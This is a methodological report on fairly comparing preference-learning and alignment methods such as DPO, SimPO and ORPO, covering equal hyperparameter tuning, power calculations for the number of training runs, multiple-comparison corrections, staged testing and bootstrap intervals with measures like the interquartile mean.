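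Tuning every method with human feedback is impractical for most human studies. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) reports five seeds per method with simulated feedback but only two with human feedback, because the human labels took so long to collect. A practical compromise is to tune both methods with a simulated rater on separate tasks, freeze the settings, and then test with people. The conclusion then applies to methods tuned in simulation, and it depends on good settings carrying over equally well for both. Either way, papers should report how many labels they used to tune each method, including the baseline.

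### Eight methods in one pipeline

Gorbatovski and colleagues used the same two training stages for DPO and seven related methods. They first trained each model to imitate example conversations from UltraChat (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), then trained it on about 61,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback. ORPO and ASFT originally combine these stages and have no $\beta$. Gorbatovski and colleagues separated the stages and added a $\beta$ to each method.

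In a preliminary test on Llama 3.1 8B, giving ORPO a separate supervised fine-tuning (SFT) stage raised its score on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.8% to 24.1%, close to DPO's 23.4%. In this benchmark, a language model compares answers with those of a reference model, and the score is corrected for length. Comparing DPO with the original ORPO would mostly have measured the effect of the missing SFT stage.

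The main search covered four learning rates, from $3\times10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$, and at least six values of $\beta$ per method, in ranges suited to each: 0.001 to 0.1 for DPO, for example, and 0.05 to 5 for SimPO. There were exceptions, such as a single learning rate for SimPO on the 8B model, so the number of settings varied. These are the win rates (%) of the tuned Llama models, with the benchmark's interval in brackets for ArenaHard, a second test scored by a language model:

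| Method | Objective | Settings tried, 8B | AlpacaEval 2, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 8B | ArenaHard, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | – | 5.0 | 10.3 | 2.6 (2.1–3.2) |
| DPO | Pairwise | 18 | 11.4 | 26.8 | 19.0 (17.1–20.8) |
| IPO | Pairwise | 18 | 11.2 | 28.2 | 19.1 (17.5–20.6) |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 7 | 10.6 | 27.7 | 21.5 (19.6–23.4) |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 24 | 10.7 | 28.3 | 20.9 (18.9–22.9) |
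| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 28 | 10.4 | 23.2 | 17.3 (15.5–19.1) |
| NCA | Pointwise | 36 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 15.1 (13.6–16.7) |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 24 | 10.6 | 23.2 | 15.2 (13.7–16.8) |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 24 | 10.6 | 20.8 | 13.5 (11.9–15.0) |

The AlpacaEval standard errors are roughly 0.5 points for the 3B model and 0.8 for the 8B model, which give 95% margins of about ±1 and ±1.6 points. No method clearly beats DPO. The largest AlpacaEval lead over it is 1.4 points, with a standard error of about 1.1, and SimPO's 2.5-point lead on ArenaHard is about 1.8 standard errors. On a simpler task, summarising Reddit posts with the 3B model, seven of the eight methods won 90–93% of comparisons and ASFT won 87%. Most of the advantages developers had claimed over DPO disappeared once every method used the same pipeline and was tuned separately.

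Some differences remained. On Mistral 7B, SimPO beat IPO by 6.4 points on ArenaHard but lost to it by 1.5 points on AlpacaEval, so a developer who reported only one benchmark could have claimed a win for either method.

All these intervals account only for uncertainty in the evaluation. Each score comes from a single training run, the best of 7 to 36, chosen using the same AlpacaEval results that are reported. Five new runs of each winning configuration on the 8B model would have taken 40 to 80 GPU-days, or 6–12% of the 651 the project used. Five of the eight methods also did best at the highest or lowest learning rate tried on that model, so the search may have missed their best settings.

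### Pairwise and pointwise objectives

Gorbatovski and colleagues did find one difference that remained after tuning, between pairwise and pointwise methods. The loss in pairwise methods such as DPO depends only on the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. Pointwise methods such as ASFT raise the preferred answer's score and lower the rejected answer's score separately. Suppose the preferred answer scores 3 and the rejected one 1, with $\beta = 1$. Lowering both scores by 1 leaves a pairwise loss unchanged but reduces ASFT's loss from 1.36 to 0.82, although the ranking is no better. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise training wastes some of a model's capacity on such shifts. This would matter most when the task is hard enough to strain that capacity but not too hard for the model to learn. Simulations with tiny networks, repeated 1,000 times, are consistent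 with this explanation.

On Llama 8B, all four pairwise methods beat all four pointwise ones on every benchmark, with an average AlpacaEval lead of 5.1 points. There are 70 ways to split eight methods into two groups of four, so the probability of this exact split by chance is 1/70, or 0.014, which is the smallest p-value the test can give. All four measures on the 8B model give this p-value, but they assess the same eight trained models, so they do not count as four separate confirmations.

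Eight single runs are weak evidence, but the result is probably not a tuning artefact. The pointwise methods had at least as many settings to choose from, so picking the best setting should have favoured them, if anything. The 5.1-point gap between the groups would fall within two standard errors only if single runs had a standard deviation of at least 3.6 points. The groups also stay separate when each method is scored by the average of its three best settings.

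The same clean split appeared on Mistral 7B and on mathematics problems with Qwen 2.5 14B, where the pairwise methods averaged 31.5–32.8% and the pointwise ones 30.8–31.0%. It did not appear consistently on Llama 3B or Qwen 7B. The mathematics results list four seeds, but these are almost certainly repeated samples of answers rather than repeated training, because even the untrained Qwen model has a standard deviation across seeds. Together, the results make a pairwise advantage likely on some models, but they can't establish the order of the methods within either group.

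### When a method needs less tuning

Needing little tuning is a legitimate advantage, and equal tuning can seem unfair to a method that has it. Most users won't train 18 versions of a model, and they may be better off with a method that scores slightly lower at its best but is hard to misconfigure. Researchers can test for this advantage by comparing scores at several search budgets, since one method may lead after a single trial and another after twenty. From the log of a random search, they can estimate the expected result after one, five or twenty-five trials, using fresh runs to score the settings chosen at each budget.

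Researchers can't assume that a method with few settings is easy to tune. *SimPER* (2025) presents a method with nothing to tune except the learning rate. But its search for DPO goes no lower than a $\beta$ of 0.01, and Gorbatovski and colleagues got their best DPO result on Llama 8B at 0.003, so the baseline may have been too weak for a fair test. Removing a setting also amounts to fixing it at one value. The original ORPO and ASFT losses correspond to a $\beta$ of 1, and tuning $\beta$ raised AlpacaEval scores on the 8B model by 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 points for ASFT.

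Claims about a method's sensitivity to hyperparameters also depend on the range searched. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024) recommends SimPO as a starting point because its results varied little across settings, while DPO became less stable at low $\beta$. *ξ-DPO* (2026) argues that SimPO's own $\beta$ is hard to tune robustly. Both could be right, since almost any method looks stable over a narrow enough range. SimPO's developers searched $\beta$ only from 2.0 to 2.5, whereas the values commonly tried for DPO span a factor of ten. A fair test of sensitivity would use the range a newcomer to each method might try, chosen before anyone sees the scores.

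## Working out how many runs are needed

Before training anything, experimenters can estimate how many runs a comparison will take. To do this, they need an estimate of how much results vary from run to run, and they have to decide how small a difference is worth detecting.

### The basic formula

Suppose each method has $n$ independent runs, single runs of either method have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the new method's true advantage is $\delta$. The observed lead then varies around $\delta$ with a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. A two-sided test at the 5% level counts a lead as significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. In a normal distribution, 80% of values lie above the point 0.84 standard deviations below the mean. So the lead will pass the threshold 80% of the time if $\delta$ is 0.84 standard errors above it:

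$$\delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}.$$

Solving for $n$, and writing $z_{\text{error}}$ for the 1.96 and $z_{\text{power}}$ for the 0.84, gives

$$n \approx 2\,(z_{\text{error}} + z_{\text{power}})^2\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2 \approx 15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

The multiplier rises from 15.7 to 21.0 for 90% power, and to 23.4 for 80% power in a test at the 1% level. Because the formula divides by $\delta^2$, detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs.

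This calculation treats $\sigma$ as known. In practice, experimenters estimate it from the same runs and use a t-test, which has a higher threshold in small samples. The threshold is 2.31 standard errors with five runs per method and 2.10 with ten. Planning for a t-test adds about one run per method, which matters only when the total is small.

| True difference | In points, if $\sigma$ = 16 | Runs per method, normal, 80% power | t-test, 80% power | t-test, 90% power |
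|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25σ | 4 | 252 | 253 | 338 |
| 0.5σ | 8 | 63 | 64 | 86 |
| 0.75σ | 12 | 28 | 29 | 39 |
| 1σ | 16 | 16 | 17 | 23 |
| 1.5σ | 24 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| 2σ | 32 | 4 | 6 | 7 |

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, measured power by simulating thousands of experiments. Welch's t-test detected a true difference of 1σ between normally distributed scores 12% of the time with three runs per method, 27% with five, 55% with ten and 86% with twenty. The normal approximation gives 23%, 35%, 61% and 89%, which is nearly double the simulated power at three runs but close to it at twenty.

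Often the budget fixes $n$. Rearranging the formula then gives the smallest difference that $n$ runs can reliably detect, which is about $3.96\,\sigma/\sqrt{n}$.

| Runs per method | Normal approximation | t-test | In points, if $\sigma$ = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.29σ | 3.07σ | 49 |
| 5 | 1.77σ | 2.02σ | 32 |
| 10 | 1.25σ | 1.32σ | 21 |
| 20 | 0.89σ | 0.91σ | 15 |
| 50 | 0.56σ | 0.57σ | 9 |
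| 100 | 0.40σ | 0.40σ | 6 |

In *AdaStop*, Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2023) counted the runs in 18 papers from one 2022 conference, all of which used MuJoCo, the simulator behind HalfCheetah and Hopper. Eleven of the papers used three to five runs, which is enough to detect differences of two or three standard deviations. On the hammering task described earlier, where the standard deviations were 40 and 45 points, five runs per method could reliably detect only a gap of about 86 points or more on a 100-point scale. If the true gap were the observed 30 points, detecting it would take about 33 runs per method.

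The formula needs the standard deviation between independent training runs. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) warns against substituting the variation between checkpoints of one run or the sampling error of a test set, which are easier to obtain but may be much smaller.

If both methods share seeds or label sets, the paired version is $n \approx 7.85\,(\sigma_d/\delta)^2$, where $\sigma_d$ is the standard deviation of the paired differences. Using a t-test requires about two more pairs. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained agents with and without a memory (an LSTM network) on a small grid-world task, using 30 shared seeds. For that comparison, the normal formula gives 43 pairs to detect a gap of 5 points in final success rate, 11 pairs for 10 points, and 3 pairs for 20 points. Three pairs are too few, because a t-test would then detect a 20-point gap less than 40% of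 the time. It would take at least five pairs to detect it 80% of the time.

### A worked pilot

Colas and colleagues planned an experiment this way in their 2018 tutorial. They compared two versions of DDPG on HalfCheetah, one that explores by adding noise to its actions and one that adds it to the network's parameters. In a pilot with five runs each, action noise averaged 3,523 points with a standard deviation of 1,341, and parameter noise averaged 4,905 with a standard deviation of 990. The difference of 1,382 points gave p = 0.10 in Welch's test.

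They then estimated how often a test would miss a true difference of 1,382 points. With five runs per method it would miss the difference 51% of the time, and with ten runs 19% of the time, so they chose ten.

The formula above gives a larger number. When two standard deviations differ, $\sigma$ is the square root of the average variance:

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1341^2 + 990^2}{2}} \approx 1{,}179, \qquad n \approx 15.7\left(\frac{1179}{1382}\right)^2 \approx 11.4.$$

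That rounds up to 12, or 13 after the t-test adjustment. The discrepancy arises because Colas and colleagues calculated the 51% and 19% for a one-sided test, which can only detect an advantage for parameter noise and uses a threshold of 1.645 instead of 1.96. But their p-value of 0.10 is two-sided. A two-sided test would miss the difference about two-thirds of the time with five runs and 31% of the time with ten. A one-sided test is legitimate if the experimenters commit to it beforehand and would treat a large loss the same as no difference. Few papers meet that condition, so the two-sided number is the safer default.

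With ten runs each, the averages were 3,690 and 5,323, and the difference was significant. The tutorial reports p = 0.0037, but a two-sided Welch test on its means and standard deviations gives about 0.011. Action noise had the larger standard deviation in the pilot (1,341 against 990) but the smaller one in the main experiment (1,086 against 1,454).

### Plan for the smallest difference that matters

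Colas and colleagues chose their number of runs by assuming that the true difference equaled the one observed in their pilot. This is risky because the pilot's 95% interval for the difference was about −360 to 3,130 points. If the true difference were half the observed one, the experiment would need four times as many runs.

A better value for $\delta$ is the smallest effect of interest, meaning the smallest difference that would change what a reader does. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) also recommends basing the difference on what the researcher would care about, and takes the standard deviation from a pilot. If an improvement below 700 points (about 20% of the weaker version's average) wouldn't justify switching methods, the HalfCheetah comparison needs 46 runs of each. This $\delta$ isn't a prediction of the true advantage, so if that turns out to be 1,400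 points, the experiment will have more power than planned.

Leads taken from published papers are an even worse basis for planning, because small experiments exaggerate the effects they detect. In the invented example from the start of this report, each method had five runs, the true advantage was 10 points, and the standard error was 10.6 points. If we treat the standard error as known to keep the arithmetic simple, only an observed lead above $1.96 \times 10.6 \approx 21$ points is significant, so every significant lead is at least twice the true advantage. Significant leads in the right direction average 26 points.

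The exaggeration is larger when power is lower. At 33% power, the average significant lead is about 1.7 times the true one; at 50% it is 1.4 times, and at 80% about 1.1 times. If researchers mainly publish significant wins, published leads will be too large on average, even though every individual test was sound. Someone who planned a replication around the 26-point lead would choose eight runs per method and have roughly a one-in-five chance of detecting the true 10-point lead, which takes 46 runs per method to detect reliably.

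### Small pilots and the standard deviation

The standard deviation estimated from a pilot is noisy too. Colas and colleagues found that with five runs from a normal distribution, the estimate is 6% too low on average, and an estimate 40% too low is only one standard deviation below that average. They calculated that if both methods' estimates are 40% too low and the true difference is 0.9σ, experimenters using a one-sided test would plan 7 runs per method when they need 17 for 80% power. With 7 runs, they would detect the difference only about half the time.

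This case is unusually bad. If the experimenter combines the two methods' variances, the estimate of $\sigma$ is at least 40% too low in about 6% of pilots of this size. Smaller errors are common, though, and they are magnified in the required number of runs, which depends on the square of $\sigma$.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos base their calculation for fine-tuning in Greek on only three runs. They estimate that confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per condition, and that a 3.2-point effect would take about 40. Both numbers match the formula at 90% power with their standard deviation of 4.4 points. But their 95% interval for that standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points, so the 6.3-point effect could require anywhere from 3 to about 400 seeds per condition. The same problem occurred on two tasks in the safety benchmark *CRAX*, where the first three runs happened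 to agree and gave a narrower interval than all twenty runs did.

Colas and colleagues recommend a pilot of at least 20 runs, which is more than most finished experiments have. To avoid running that many, an experimenter can borrow the standard deviation from old runs of the same code on the same task, provided the label budget is similar, or plan with a deliberately high value of $\sigma$. To have an 80% chance of planning enough runs, an experimenter can multiply the calculated number by about 1.7 after a pilot of five runs per method, or by about 1.25 after one of twenty. For the HalfCheetah pilot, the five-run multiplier raises 12 runs to 20.

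Simulation can replace the formula when scores are far from normal. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) used it after a five-seed comparison failed to show an advantage for its method, Simple-PAT. The researchers resampled each method's five scores, multiplied the baselines' scores by 1.5 to create a known difference, and ran their test on 4,000 of these simulated experiments. The test detected the difference 33% of the time with five seeds, 69% with ten and 84% with fifteen. These figures are probably a little high, because resampling five values reproduces only about 80% of the population's variance.

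Lowering $\sigma$ is an alternative to adding runs. Verma found that a model with weights stored at four-bit precision varied about a third as much between seeds as the standard version, which cut the number of runs needed for the same claim from 56 to about 7, though the claim then applies to four-bit training. Testing each agent more often usually helps less. In Reveron-Fonseca's experiment, evaluating every agent three times would only reduce the number of pairs needed from 43 to 36.

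The number of pairs needed depends on the ratio $\sigma/\delta$, so a measure that reduces the noise can still require more pairs if it reduces the difference by a larger factor. Reveron-Fonseca also scored each run by its average over training and needed only 9 pairs to detect a 5-point gap on that scale. But the memory agent's lead was 25 points in final success and only 6 points in the training average. Detecting that lead would take about two pairs using final success and six or seven using the training average, before any adjustment for the t-test. The worst choice was a yes-or-no verdict on whether a run had "acquired" the task, which would need 93 pairs to detect a 10-point difference in the share of successful runs.

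### The uncertainty in labels saved

Claims about feedback efficiency are often in labels: "our method saves 250 labels". The same reasoning gives the uncertainty of such a number. Suppose method A leads method B by $\hat\Delta$ when both have 500 labels, and B's average score rises by $s$ for every extra label. B would then need about

$$\hat L = \frac{\hat\Delta}{s}$$

extra labels to catch up, and the 95% margin on that estimate is

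$$\text{margin} \approx \frac{t\,\sigma\sqrt{2/n}}{s},$$

where $t$ is the t-test's threshold.

In an invented example, B's normalised return rises by 0.2 between 500 and 1,000 labels, so $s$ is 0.0004 per label. Returns from single runs have a standard deviation of 0.2, and each method has ten runs. The margin on the lead is $2.10 \times 0.2 \times \sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.19$, which corresponds to about 470 labels. If A leads by 0.1, its estimated saving is 250 labels, with an interval from −220 to 720. The interval includes zero, so ten runs of each method aren't enough to tell whether A saves any labels. Detecting a true saving of 250 labels with 80% power would take about 63 runs of each method, and measuring it to within 100 labels would take about 190.

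This calculation assumes that B's curve is straight over the relevant range, that the runs are independent and about equally variable for both methods, and that the experimenter knows the slope exactly. The last assumption is the weakest. With ten runs of B at each budget, the rise of 0.2 has a standard error of 0.09, so the slope is barely distinguishable from zero. Fieller's method, a standard way to get an interval for a ratio of two uncertain quantities, widens the interval from (−220, 720) to roughly (−750, 1,250). The wider interval extends far outside the two budgets tested, where nobody has checked that the curve is straight.

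The margin is much wider when the curve is flat. If B's score rose by only 0.02 over the same 500 labels, the margin would be 4,700 labels even with the slope known exactly. If the data are compatible with a slope of zero, the interval for labels saved may have no upper limit. The problem comes from the task, because a difference in score can't be reliably converted into a number of labels when extra labels barely change the score. Experimenters should estimate savings where the curve is steep and report the difference in score where it is flat.

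### "As good with half the labels"

Showing that method A performs as well as method B with fewer labels doesn't require dividing by a slope, but it does require a different test, because a non-significant difference may be a false negative. Suppose A averages 68% success with 250 labels and B averages 70% with 500, over ten runs each with a standard deviation of 16 points. The difference is far from significant, but the data are compatible with A being 14 points worse.

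The experimenter should instead choose a margin $m$, the largest drop in score that a user would accept in return for using fewer labels, and show that A scores less than $m$ below B. In this non-inferiority test, the experimenter calculates a 90% interval for A's score minus B's and checks that the lower end is above $-m$. The false-positive rate is 5% because 5% of such intervals lie entirely above the true value. An equivalence test also requires the upper end to be below $+m$, which is unnecessary here because it would be fine for A to be better with half the labels.

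If the two methods are truly equal, 80% power takes about $12.4\,(\sigma/m)^2$ runs per method for non-inferiority and $17.1\,(\sigma/m)^2$ for equivalence, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $m$ is the margin. With a standard deviation of 16 points and a margin of 5, that is 127 and 176 runs. A margin of 10 points reduces these to 32 and 44. If A is 2 points worse, showing that it is less than 5 points worse takes about 350 runs per method.

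The margin also has to be well below the drop in B's score when its labels are halved. Suppose B scores 70% with 500 labels and 67% with 250. With a margin of 5 points, B with 250 labels would count as being as good as B with 500, so A could pass without being any more efficient than B. The experiment therefore needs runs of B at the smaller budget to measure the drop.

Reveron-Fonseca specified in advance that the memory agent had to lead by at least 15 points over a memoryless agent of the same size that could see a clock. It led by 3.3 points, with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 6.0. This lead was statistically significant, but a significance test alone would have been misleading. The whole interval lay below 15, so the data ruled out an advantage as large as the claim required.

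### Several comparisons in one paper

A typical paper compares its method with several baselines on several tasks and budgets. The Bonferroni correction, used earlier for the 56 Atari games, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. It requires fewer extra runs than people may expect. Keeping 80% power for each comparison takes about 1.5 times as many runs with five comparisons as with one, 1.7 times with ten and 1.9 times with twenty.

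Holm's correction gives the same protection as Bonferroni's and never finds fewer differences. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Suppose comparing a method with four baselines gives p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.20. Bonferroni's threshold is 0.0125 for all four, so only the first passes. Holm's thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so the first three pass.

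The correction depends on which tests count as one family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of training language models on random rewards, applies Holm's method separately to seven families of 10 to 150 tests, 290 in all. This limits the chance of any false positives to 5% in each family, but the chance of at least one across the paper can reach 30% if the families are independent and no real differences exist. Large families also need more runs because the number of runs limits how small a permutation test's p-value can be. A test that flips the signs of ten paired differences can't give a p-value below 2/1,024, or about 0.002. Holm's first threshold in a family of 150 tests is about 0.0003, so no comparison could pass with ten pairs.

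Reveron-Fonseca kept the family at three planned comparisons even after deciding not to run one of them. Keeping the original count prevents researchers from loosening the significance threshold by dropping comparisons that look unpromising.

Some claims need no correction for multiple comparisons. If a paper claims that A beats all four of its baselines, all four tests have to succeed, so testing each at the 5% level keeps the false-positive rate for the whole claim at or below 5%. But this requirement lowers power, because four independent tests with 80% power each will all succeed only 41% of the time. Naming one main comparison before the experiment also removes the need for a correction, as long as the paper presents the rest as exploratory. Patterson and colleagues recommend narrowing the question, for example by adding a new component to two existing algorithms and comparing each only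 with its original version.

### Adding runs in stages

Experimenters often run five seeds, look at the result, and add more if it is promising but not significant. Each look is another chance of a false positive. If they test at the 5% level after each of five equal batches and stop at the first significant result, two identical methods will appear to differ about 14% of the time.

Staged designs let experimenters check results partway through and still control the false positive rate. The simplest design divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of planned checks, so an experimenter who plans two checks tests at 2.5% each time. The comparison in *Procedural Adversarial Learning* was inconclusive after five seeds, but with fifteen seeds p was below 0.002 against every baseline, which would be significant at the 2.5% threshold.

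AdaStop, Mathieu and colleagues' procedure, is more efficient. The experimenter fixes the number of stages and the runs per stage in advance. After each stage, the software shuffles scores between methods many times, swapping only scores from the same stage, to estimate how large a lead would arise by chance. It declares a difference if the real lead is extreme enough. Each stage uses up part of a 5% limit on the chance of any false positive, and this limit holds even when AdaStop compares several methods at once. The guarantee is exact when testing whether the methods have identical score distributions, but only approximate when testing whether they have equal means.

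Mathieu and colleagues tested AdaStop on real HalfCheetah scores from SAC and TD3, a related algorithm. With up to five stages of four runs, it detected the difference 82% of the time and used 12 runs per method on average. They compare this with the 15 runs that ordinary tests needed for 80% power on the same data. The average saving is modest, and the experimenter must be prepared to do 20 runs per method. Very small stages also make the early tests of little use. With two runs per method, four scores can be split into two pairs in only three ways, so even the most extreme result has a p-value of 1/3.

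The procedure usually saves no runs when methods perform alike, because it continues to the last stage. On Hopper, AdaStop used all 30 runs per method for SAC and PPO, and Mathieu and colleagues describe the two as performing equally. That conclusion is too strong, because this many runs can miss a difference of about 0.7σ. To claim equality, they would need to set a margin and run an equivalence test.

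Stopping early also exaggerates the estimated effect, because an experiment is most likely to stop when chance has widened the gap between the methods. Experimenters can avoid both problems almost entirely by estimating the standard deviation within each method after the first few runs, then recalculating $n$ and adding runs accordingly, without looking at which method is ahead. The pilot runs then count towards the main experiment, which is valuable when every run uses up human labels.

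### More tasks or more runs

A fixed compute budget leaves one more decision. Suppose an experimenter can afford 80 runs per method and divides them equally among $m$ tasks, with $n$ runs on each. If the tasks are a sample from a wider population, the variance of the average lead is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{m} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{mn},$$

where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true advantage from task to task. The second term depends only on the total, $mn$, so spreading the runs over more tasks reduces the first term at no cost to the second. This table uses $\tau = 10$ points and $\sigma = 20$ points:

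| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error, average over all such tasks | Standard error, single task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| 8 | 10 | 4.7 | 8.9 |
| 16 | 5 | 4.0 | 12.6 |
| 40 | 2 | 3.5 | 20.0 |

For a general claim, more tasks are better. If the claim is only about the average over the named tasks, $\tau$ drops out and every row has the same standard error, 3.2 points. The last column shows that with few runs per task, the experiment cannot establish on which tasks the method works or fails.

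Each new task also needs set-up work, such as tuning, reference runs on the true reward and tests without labels. If this takes $c$ runs per method for each task, the best number of runs per task for the general claim is about $\sqrt{2c}\,\sigma/\tau$. With the values above and ten set-up runs, that is about nine.

Repeated-run studies support this. Agarwal and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals needed 20 to 30 runs to be reliable for a single Atari game, but only 5 to 10 runs per game for scores combined across games. *Position* used about 334,000 runs for each pairing of eight algorithms with fourteen simple environments, and found that adding environments made it easier to identify the best algorithm. Its estimate of the runs needed is high, at hundreds to thousands, partly because it applied a strict correction for 112 comparisons, one for each pairing. With that correction, the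 intervals for average performance were still 0.15 wide at 100 runs per pairing, on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. Without it, they would be a little over half as wide.

The same trade-off applies within a task whose layout changes from episode to episode. Reveron-Fonseca could use 21 pairs of runs to estimate the gap between the two agents to within 5 points on a fixed set of 64 maps. Estimating the gap on new maps with the same precision, while still testing on 64, would take 178 pairs. Adding test maps takes far less compute than adding runs, because it requires more evaluation but no more training.

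Some tasks need more runs than others. In *CRAX*, ten runs gave 95% intervals of about 5% on the steadiest tasks and 30% on the most variable ones, a sixfold difference in relative spread. For a given total number of runs, an average over a fixed set of tasks is most precise when each task's share of the runs is proportional to its standard deviation. If two tasks have standard deviations of 5 and 30 points and each method gets 20 runs, using three runs on the first task and seventeen on the second, instead of ten on each, cuts the variance of the average by a third.

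## Reporting intervals instead of single scores

Suppose two methods each have four runs on two tasks, with these final scores on a scale from 0 to 1 (the numbers are invented):

| Method | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 |
| B | 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 |

Both methods average 0.61, so a paper that printed only the averages would report a tie. The full list shows that A usually did better but failed once.

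### The stratified bootstrap

Agarwal and colleagues recommend giving a 95% interval with every aggregate score and computing it with the stratified bootstrap. This method treats the available runs as a stand-in for all the runs a method could have produced, and repeats the experiment on them:

1. For each task, draw as many runs as the method had on that task, at random and with replacement. Some runs will appear more than once and others not at all.
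2. Compute the summary score, such as the mean or the interquartile mean (IQM), from the redrawn runs.
3. Repeat the first two steps many times. Agarwal and colleagues use 50,000 repeats.
4. Report the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the 95% interval.

To compare two methods, the analyst resamples each method's runs separately and records the difference between the two summaries. If the runs come in pairs, the analyst resamples whole pairs. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) does this with 50 seeds shared by all the variants it compares.

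"Stratified" means every redrawn experiment has the same number of runs on each task as the real one. The tasks stay fixed, so the interval applies only to those tasks. An analyst who wants to generalize to other tasks can redraw the tasks as well, which gave much wider intervals on Atari.

For A's mean of 0.61, the stratified bootstrap gives an interval from 0.44 to 0.74. Most of this width comes from the failed run, which is missing from 32% of the redrawn experiments and appears at least twice in 26%.

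Extra redraws reduce the randomness of the bootstrap procedure but add no information about the feedback method. Hesterberg (2014) explains in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* that the redrawn averages centre on the observed average, so they can't correct for an unlucky set of runs. Hesterberg suggests 10,000 redraws for routine use and at least 15,000 when accuracy matters.

### Four ways to summarise the runs

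The *interquartile mean* (IQM) is the average of the middle half of the scores pooled from all tasks. A's scores in order are 0.1, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The middle four average 0.65, so A's IQM is 0.65. B's is 0.625.

On Atari, the IQM avoids the main faults of both the mean and the median. A few games can dominate the mean. For example, the agent DreamerV2 scored more than 50 times the human level on one of 55 games. The median across games is biased when there are few runs. For SPR, the expected median with three runs differed from the expected median with 100 runs by 0.05, while the expected IQM differed by only 0.006. However, on a single task with normally distributed scores, the IQM needs about 20% more runs than the mean for the same precision.

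A *performance profile* is a curve that shows, for every score $\tau$, the share of runs that did better. With $M$ tasks, $N$ runs per task and $x_{m,n}$ for the score of run $n$ on task $m$,

$$\hat F(\tau) = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[x_{m,n} > \tau],$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Seven of A's eight runs score above 0.3, against all eight of B's. Two of A's runs score above 0.75, against one of B's. The curves therefore cross, and neither method is better at every level. If no score is negative, the area under the curve equals the mean. Agarwal and colleagues found a crossing of this kind on Atari between Rainbow and another algorithm, IQN. IQN had more runs above twice the human level, and Rainbow had more runs above most lower thresholds.

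The *optimality gap* is the average shortfall from a target score $\gamma$:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m,n} \max(0,\ \gamma - x_{m,n}).$$

Runs above the target $\gamma$ count as having a gap of zero. With normalised return in PbRL, $\gamma = 1$ is a natural choice because it matches the performance of an agent trained on the true reward. With a target of 0.7 in the example, A's gap is 0.125 and B's is 0.10, so B does better. A's failed run accounts for 60% of its gap.

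The *probability of improvement* is the chance that a run of A beats a run of B on the same task, averaged over tasks. The analyst compares every run of A with every run of B:

$$\hat P(A > B) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{1}{N_A N_B}\sum_{i=1}^{N_A}\sum_{j=1}^{N_B} S(a_{m,i},\, b_{m,j}),$$

where $S$ is 1 if A's run scores higher, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise. A earns 9.5 points out of 16 on the first task and 11.5 out of 16 on the second, for an average of 66%. This measure ignores the size of each win, so a method that is always 1% better gets the same 100% as one that is always twice as good.

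| Measure | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.61 | 0.61 | Tie |
| IQM | 0.65 | 0.625 | A |
| Optimality gap, target 0.7 | 0.125 | 0.10 | B |
| Probability of beating the other | 66% | 34% | A |

A researcher who chose among these after seeing the scores could claim a win for either method. Omi and colleagues likewise found that which of their ten algorithms looked best depended on the measure. Researchers should therefore name one main measure in advance.

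### When trimming hides a failure

A's IQM would be 0.65 whether the failed run had scored 0 or 0.6. Two papers reach different conclusions about this property. In *SUN* (2026), on exploration, one variant of the new method ranked second by IQM but fifth by median, because it collapsed on some seeds of the two hardest mazes and the IQM dropped those runs. *SUN* treats this as a reason to prefer the IQM, which describes typical performance. *R2R2* (2026), on reusing experience more intensively, treats the omission of failed runs as a drawback. Its method led by more on the mean than on the IQM, which the paper attributes to training collapses that the method prevents and the IQM leaves out.

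The right choice depends on how a failure affects the user. Typical performance is a fair guide if a failed run is easy to spot and repeat, but otherwise the failure rate is also part of the result. Repeating a PbRL run may mean paying for hundreds of new human labels, and without a true reward, someone has to watch the agent to notice that it failed.

Trimming is especially risky when there are few runs or few tasks. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues have nine runs per environment and drop the two best and two worst. If a method failed in 20% of runs, the remaining five would include no failure about 74% of the time. With four tasks, one much harder than the rest, the lowest quarter of scores that gets dropped could be every run on the hardest task. With three runs on a single task, the same rule drops nothing, so the IQM is just the mean.

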